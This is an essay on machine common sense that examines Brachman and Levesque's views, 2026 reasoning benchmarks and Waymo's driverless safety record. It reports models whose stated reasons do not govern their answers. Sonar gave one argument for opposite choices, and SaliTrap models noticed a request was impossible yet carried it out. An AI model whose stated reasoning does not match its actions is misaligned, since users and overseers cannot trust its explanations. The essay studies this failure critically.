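The best-known evidence on Levesque's side is a question that spread online in early 2026: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there.

The AI company Opper put the question to 53 models and asked for a choice and a reason. According to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 chose "walk", usually giving the short distance as the reason. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. Perplexity's Sonar model had first chosen "drive", with the argument that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the later runs it gave the same argument but chose "walk".

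Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% said "drive", so the answer is less obvious than it looks. The question is also a poor way to rank models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, got it right in all ten tries, and GPT-5.2 got it wrong in all ten.

The follow-up experiments are more informative because they test why the models fail. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times with each of several additions to the prompt.

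| Added to the question | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role for the model to play | 0% |
| Details of the user's car and where it was parked | 30% |
| An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn | 85% |
| The details and the instruction | 95% |
| All of the above | 100% |

This is almost the reverse of XYZZY, where people lack a fact and answer correctly once they have it. Extra facts about the car helped the model only a little, and it did much better when it had to state the goal before answering, so it seems to have had the relevant knowledge already. In Opper's test, the same model wrote that the user might need to drive the car into the car wash anyway, and then recommended walking.

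The remedy worked far less well inside longer prompts, though. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment on the newer Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in all 100 runs with the four-part instruction alone. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

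Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, turned the idea into a test called SaliTrap, with 1,145 requests that sound ordinary but are impossible. A user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station or prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Each request includes distracting numbers that invite a calculation. The model should point out the problem and not produce a plan. These are the results for four of the 12 models:

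| Model | Refused, giving the reason | Complied without objecting | Noticed the problem but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 60% | 16% |

These figures do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues tested each request on a strong model, kept those it failed and rewrote those it passed until the problem was harder to spot. But a sensible person should still object to these requests, and the best model in the study missed or ignored the problem almost half the time.

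Wu and colleagues argue that the models had the common sense but did not apply it. They took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked again in different words. When the new prompt revealed the problem, or asked only about the underlying fact, each model answered more than 90% correctly. That is not very surprising, since the model had already mentioned the problem in these cases. It does not show that a model had the knowledge when it complied without mentioning the problem. A second experiment covers those cases too, because it used the whole set of requests. An instruction to check first whether a task was feasible substantially raised the scores of both models tested. The instruction contained no facts about spoons or petrol stations, so the models must have had many of those facts already. But every request in the set is impossible, so the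 experiment did not test whether the instruction would also make a model object to reasonable requests.

### Newer models and unfamiliar problems

The strongest models in the SaliTrap study date from April 2026, and scores on at least one similar test have risen a lot since then. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions, with six possible answers each. Its designers wanted questions that people with no special training would find easier than machines did. Nine people averaged 83.7%. SimpleBench reported a score of 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, and its leaderboard later had Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Claude Fable reached 81.9% in 2026, according to the site's introduction, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a company that makes an AI browser,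 gives the leaderboard for 8 September, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human average.

The lead over people is too small to mean much. Each of the nine answered 25 questions, or 225 in all, so the margin of error is about five points either way. It is safer to say that the best models now match people, after trailing them by about 40 points two years earlier.

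Models also get more help on SimpleBench than on SaliTrap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reproduces the standard prompt in its description, *SimpleBench*. The prompt instructs models to "always pick the most realistic answer" and to think step by step, and the right answer is among the six options. In the car wash question and in SaliTrap, nothing suggests that the user's plan might be bad, so the model has to raise the objection itself, which is closer to how people usually use common sense in daily life.

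*BrainBench* (2026) notes that the leading models already score close to humans on most of the older common-sense benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to favour human experts. That gain challenges Levesque less than success at problems unlike any in the training data would, because his argument does not deny that machines can become experts.

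The ARC-AGI tests aim at exactly that. In the second version, the solver has to work out the rule that transforms coloured grids from a few examples. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that people's proper score is about 53%, not the 100% on the official leaderboard, and that machines have overtaken them. The third version consists of small games with no instructions. When it appeared in early 2026, people solved every game and every leading model scored below 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. The scoring is severe, since a model that takes ten times as many steps as a person gets 1% for that game. Even so, those models were clearly much worse than people at finding out how an unfamiliar thing works by trying it.

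This evidence counts against the claim that a trained system can't go beyond its samples. It is more favorable to the claim that people have something more. In the car wash experiments, models did better when a prompt made them consider the goal before answering, which is roughly what Levesque thinks the driver does in a white-out. But the same trained network did the considering, so if there are two mechanisms here, both came from training on data.

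### Brachman and Levesque on language models

Brachman moved some way towards this view. In the Institute for Experiential AI's question-and-answer session *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (May 2024), he said that ChatGPT had shown common-sense reasoning "in certain limited ways" and that some very large neural networks gave convincing answers to everyday questions. He compared most work so far to "fact calculators", which answer one query at a time. For Brachman, common sense is sensible behaviour overall, and a system has to combine many small facts in light of its goals and the effects of its actions. He expected that neural networks would need other technology to do this, and he found it hard to see how they could take advice about one particular belief. But he thought it "not inconceivable" that a purely neural system could manage it.

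He also said that very young children arguably learn general truths about the world from very large amounts of data, through their senses and by handling things. Teaching builds on these truths later. This is a significant concession, because if children get their first common sense this way, the 2017 argument can only be that the machines of the time were learning from the wrong data or in the wrong way, not that learning from data never produces common sense.

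TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, an interview with both authors, describes them as cautiously excited about language models. Levesque, the more critical of the two, said that a system needs to do more than know the right things and recite them when asked, because its principles have to "actually guide the behavior". A model that explains why a request is impossible and then tries to carry it out anyway does not meet this requirement.

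Levesque also complained that there is "so little understanding" of how language models arrive at particular answers. The example of the trillion numbers supports this complaint better than it supports the argument about learning. A benchmark is a sample too, and we can learn very little from 213 questions about an event that happens once in a million cases. Someone who knows how an adding machine works can trust it with a sum that nobody has tried before, but nobody yet understands language models well enough to trust one in this way, however high its score.

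## What common sense is, how to build it, and when to trust a machine

Brachman and Levesque wanted a machine that people could trust because it acts for reasons they can follow. They thought it would need common sense, which *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines as the ability to use ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge effectively to reach ordinary, practical goals.

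Common sense is therefore an ability, and someone could know a great deal without having it, because the knowledge has to affect what the person does when it matters. The knowledge is the kind nearly everyone picks up by living in the world, such as that dropped objects fall, and the goals are things like making dinner or getting to work. Common sense is the everyday part of intelligence, which Levesque had defined in much the same way in 2017. *Real and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a reader's review, quotes him as saying that people behave intelligently when they make effective use of what they know to get what they want.

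The word "experiential" is a change of emphasis from Levesque's 2017 book, where he wrote that people learn most of what they know through language. The two claims are compatible if language builds on knowledge gained from experience, as Brachman later said it does when children learn.

### Expertise, facts and habits

Most of AI's successes have been in expertise, such as playing Go, recognising faces or diagnosing infections. These systems are brittle, meaning that they fail badly just outside their area. The hand-written expert systems of the 1980s were known for this fault, and Brachman and Levesque say that it applies equally to systems trained on large amounts of data. Brittleness does no harm to a program that only plays chess, but a program that also has to deal with what happens in the room, such as a fire alarm going off, needs common sense.

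Rationality is broader than common sense. Kautz points out that it covers problems of any difficulty and any amount of reasoning, whereas common sense has to be quick. TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* quotes the book's view that something is not common sense "if it takes a sizable amount of mental effort". That describes people reasonably well, since they tire easily, but it is less clear why it should apply to a machine. A language model that gets the car wash question right only after writing out the goal and the steps arguably fails the definition, but its user would hardly mind unless the delay did harm.

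Cyc, a knowledge base that Doug Lenat and others began building around 1984, is the authors' main example of the difference between common sense and a store of facts. It contains millions of rules and concepts that people normally leave unsaid, such as that someone who dies stays dead. By 2019 it also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. In one demonstration, Lenat had it draw complicated conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*.

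Brachman and Levesque had Cyc in mind, among other systems, when they wrote of "fact calculators", where the user chooses the question and is the only one with a use for the answer. Cyc had no goal that depended on what happened to Juliet. Brachman and Levesque thought more facts would not fix this, because a system also has to work out which of its millions of facts matter in its present situation, and when to stop looking. They thought Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank had come closer. Both had proposed storing knowledge as remembered situations, which suggest what to look for next, but neither had a complete system for controlling the search.

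The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, as in recognising a face, and System 2, which is slow and methodical, as in planning a six-week trip. Brachman and Levesque think common sense has some features of both. In TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, Brachman places it in the middle, where another psychologist, Kenneth Hammond, had put what he called "quasi-rationality".

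People do much of what they do each day by habit, and they need common sense when something unusual interrupts a routine. They remember something similar, adapt it to the new situation and carry on, and they turn to slower analysis only if that fails. Levesque's example is a driver who sees a squirrel holding a thimble at the side of the road. The driver has never seen this before but knows at once that it is harmless and keeps going. So common sense also tells people when they can ignore something strange, and a car would need the same ability to avoid stopping for everything unfamiliar.

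### The knowledge representation hypothesis

To build this ability, the authors rely on the knowledge representation hypothesis, which Levesque takes from the philosopher Brian Smith. As Marshall explains it, a system that behaves intelligently because of what it knows has stored symbols with two properties:

1. People outside the system can read the symbols as statements that it believes.
2. The symbols affect what the system does. It derives new statements from the old ones by rules, and some of the new ones concern what to do next.

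Suppose a delivery robot contains the sentence "the bridge on Elm Street is closed" and takes another road. If someone deletes the sentence, the robot should drive to the bridge. No part of a thermostat can be read as the sentence "the room is cold", even though we might say that the thermostat "believes" it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that talk of beliefs is often just a useful way to predict behaviour, which he calls taking the intentional stance. Smith's hypothesis is stronger, since it requires the beliefs to be physically present in the system and to affect what it does.

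The idea goes back to Gottfried Leibniz in the seventeenth century. In arithmetic, we manipulate written marks, and we get the right answer because the rules for the marks match how numbers behave. Leibniz hoped that the right notation would let us calculate with ideas in the same way.

People can say what they know, work out what would follow if things were different, and learn about the world by reading. These abilities support the hypothesis, because a store of symbolic beliefs would explain all of them. Kautz quotes Levesque and his co-author as asking what alternative there is for common sense in AI, and answering "so far, none".

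That argument was stronger in early 2022 than it is now. Language models can do all of these things to some extent, although nobody gave them a knowledge base. They may be the missing alternative, or training may produce something like a knowledge base inside them, in a form that people can't easily read. Kautz mentions research of this kind, on when a neural network amounts to a known method of reasoning about probabilities. If it succeeded, Smith's hypothesis could be true of neural networks too, and the dispute would be about whether people have to write the knowledge down.

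Levesque admitted in 2017 that nobody knew which symbols a machine would need or how it should process them. McCarthy had suggested formal logic, but ordinary logic permits too many conclusions, since any statement follows from two beliefs that contradict each other. Many valid conclusions are useless, and others take too long to reach. Logic also doesn't guarantee some assumptions that people rely on, such as that a lemon they haven't seen is yellow.

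### The design in *Machines Like Us*

The 2022 book proposes a knowledge base in two parts. The world model describes particular things, such as this car, that traffic light and the shop on the next street, and their present state. The conceptual model describes kinds of things, such as traffic lights in general, and the properties they can have.

Both rest on a set of very general assumptions, which Kautz calls "a theory of everything". There are physical things, such as owls and lakes, and non-physical things, such as numbers and stories. Things can come into existence and cease to exist. Events happen at ordered moments in time and change the properties of things. A program lacks even these seemingly obvious assumptions unless somebody builds them in or the program learns them. The authors add simple accounts of how objects behave, what people believe and want, and what causes what.

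Many properties in the conceptual model are defaults, which the system assumes unless it learns otherwise. A birthday party is normally on or near the birthday, with games, cake and singing. If Sarah had her party a month late, the world model records that, and the general idea of a birthday party doesn't change. Her late party would, however, disprove a strict logical rule that all birthday parties take place near the birthday.

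The system reasons up from observations to an explanation of them, and down from a goal to a plan for reaching it. The authors describe the procedures in plain language, and Kautz thinks a moderately skilled programmer could turn them into working code.

Brachman told TechTalks that the design is a hypothesis, which future work might disprove. He would leave vision and hearing to neural networks. He did not know whether people should enter the rest of the knowledge themselves or find another way for a machine to learn it. He told TechTarget that the book was "a good start" and that a working system would need much more.

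### The light that stays red

The book's main example shows the parts working together. An automated driver is on its way to a shop and stops at a red light, which is still red five minutes later. In terms of the design, the reasoning might run as follows:

1. By default, a red light turns green within a few minutes. This one has not, so the driver can't just carry on with its routine.
2. It looks for an explanation. Machines sometimes break, and a broken light may stay red indefinitely, so waiting is pointless.
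3. It still wants to reach the shop, so it makes a new plan. It turns round, goes down a block and crosses at the next junction.

Now suppose it is 4 July and the driver hears a marching band coming closer. The most likely explanation is that the street is closed for an Independence Day parade. The first plan might fail, because the parade could block the next junction as well. The driver should look for a route that doesn't cross the parade or, if there is none, go to a similar shop on its own side of the parade. To choose another shop, it has to know why it was going to the first one, so a route planner that has only the address can't do this.

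Kautz admires the example but doubts that the procedures could handle it in general. Any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations. The light may be broken, or there may be a parade, a passing motorcade or a fault in the car's camera. Kautz argues that the system needs a consistent way to choose the most likely explanation, and that this requires probabilities. Researchers spent years trying to do without probabilities, and had to write rules to break the tie between each pair of explanations in every situation. With 20 explanations there are 190 pairs. If ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is a holiday, could affect the choice, there are 1,024 combinations, which makes 194,560 cases to settle.

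Using probabilities avoids most of this work. Suppose a stuck light is 100 times as likely to be due to a fault as to a parade, and a driver is 1,000 times as likely to hear a marching band during a parade as otherwise. Hearing the band multiplies the odds of a parade by 1,000, so a parade is now ten times as likely as a fault. The driver needs no rule about bands and broken lights. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s, do this for many connected facts at once.

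Brachman and Levesque could reply that common sense doesn't have to find the best explanation. Brachman told TechTalks about "rough-and-ready guesses", and according to the 2021 paper, people turn to deeper analysis when a first idea fails. A driver who wrongly thinks the light is broken loses a few minutes on a detour and can then think again. They could add that, as Levesque noted in 2017, methods based on probability, like those based on logic, can produce irrelevant conclusions or take too long to calculate.

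This is a good reply when the car is standing still and a mistake would do little harm, but a poor one when the car might drive through a red light because it has concluded that the light is broken. In that case, it matters a great deal whether the chance of error is one in ten or one in a million. Still, Kautz objects only to the reasoning procedures, not to the larger hypothesis. He regards a Bayesian network as a perfectly good way of representing knowledge, so adding probabilities would leave most of the design intact.

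### Reasons, advice and autonomy

Both books end with a warning about autonomy. In the first, Levesque expected to see systems that handle normal circumstances well but not unexpected ones, and he wrote that they should not receive "the autonomy appropriate only for agents of common sense". The reviewer in *Real and Artificial Intelligence* takes this to rule out self-driving cars. Airline pilots use an autopilot, but they watch it and can take over.

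Levesque was much less worried about superintelligence. He compared building a superintelligent machine by accident to putting a man on the moon by accident. That may be a fair answer to anyone who fears an accident, but people spent years trying to reach the moon, so the comparison isn't reassuring if companies are trying to build such a machine. Levesque also doubted that anyone would find general intelligence worth paying for, but the market for general-purpose language models shows he was wrong about at least the first steps towards it. His worry about autonomy doesn't depend on either prediction, because a machine that is powerful and stupid can also do damage.

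The second book turns the warning into a rule that nobody should deploy an autonomous system without common sense. Penguin Random House, in its description of the book, gives the two requirements for trusting such a system: it must have reasons for what it does, and it must be able to accept advice. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An autonomous system will meet situations that its builders did not foresee.
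2. We can trust it in those situations only if it acts for reasons we can understand and changes its behaviour when we correct it.
3. Acting for reasons and taking advice both require putting everyday knowledge to use, which is common sense.
4. So we should not trust an autonomous system that lacks common sense.

The reasons have to come before the action and produce it, so an explanation that engineers put together after an accident does not count. Brachman's examples of advice are telling a car that a town forbids right turns, or that there is something odd about a particular light. The owner could add advice like this to a knowledge base as one sentence. Brachman said in the TechTarget interview on commonsense AI that neural networks typically could not take such small pieces of advice.

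The second premise is a stronger claim than it looks. We often trust things that have no reasons, such as a lift or a vaccine, because they have a good record in the conditions where we use them. A symbolic system can also have readable reasons without having common sense. The expert systems of the 1980s ran on explicit rules, and they were brittle too. Readable reasons make it easier to find and correct mistakes, but this advantage is smaller than the authors claim.

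### What driverless cars have done

Brachman predicted that companies would release autonomous systems without common sense and that "we'll probably see the consequences". TechTarget connects this prediction with a 2023 accident in San Francisco. A car struck a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet because it did not detect that the person was still caught in its wheels. Cruise recalled its whole fleet.

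Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much better record. It compared its cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo published the differences, and the other two columns follow from them.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo cars | Difference |
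|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,026 | about 185 | 841 fewer (82%) |
| Airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 55 fewer (95%) |

An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted 68% fewer crashes that must be reported to the police. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

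Crash figures also miss some of the failures that Brachman and Levesque had in mind. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data, because companies have to report collisions and these incidents don't involve one.

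The freeway incidents of 2026 fit this account even better. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says a video of that incident went viral. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market but continued to operate on city streets.

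A person who sees police cars spread across a freeway for the first time knows that the police want everyone to stay behind them. But construction zones are common, and Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. If the cars failed because they did not understand what a closure is for, Levesque was right that adding cases one by one does not produce understanding. They may instead have failed to detect the cones or signs in time, which would be a fault in perception, and it isn't clear from the public accounts which happened.

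So Waymo's cars are much safer than people in ordinary driving, but they sometimes act foolishly in situations where most people would not. Levesque expected this combination. His conclusion that such cars should not drive themselves is harder to defend. If Waymo's estimate is about right, and average human drivers had driven the same miles instead, a ban would have led to about 840 more injury crashes.

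The authors could answer that a good record may hide a rare disaster, as with the trillion numbers. But a road accident has a more limited worst case. An event would have to cause 55 serious-injury crashes to cancel the benefit Waymo reports in that row of the table. This is possible because the cars run similar software and one fault could affect many of them on the same day, but it is a much more specific danger than a lack of common sense. California's response was also more specific than the authors' rule, since the state withdrew permission only for the roads where the cars had failed.

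### Whether language models act on their reasons

Language models appear to meet the two requirements, because they produce reasons for nearly everything and anyone can advise them in ordinary words. But they truly meet them only if the reasons and the advice control what they do.

In several 2026 experiments on everyday reasoning, the models' reasoning did not determine what they did. Sonar gave the same argument for driving to the car wash and for walking there, so the argument cannot have decided the answer. Models in the SaliTrap test sometimes noticed that a request was impossible and went ahead anyway. Advice was also unreliable. An instruction that worked every time on its own with Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed inside a longer prompt.

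These questions were designed or chosen to catch models out, and the models often did act on what they had said. People also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, and ignore good advice. Brachman answers that most people are "generally predictable to a certain degree", especially those we know well, and that we trust them on that basis. It takes time to get to know someone that well, and developers often replace a language model within months.
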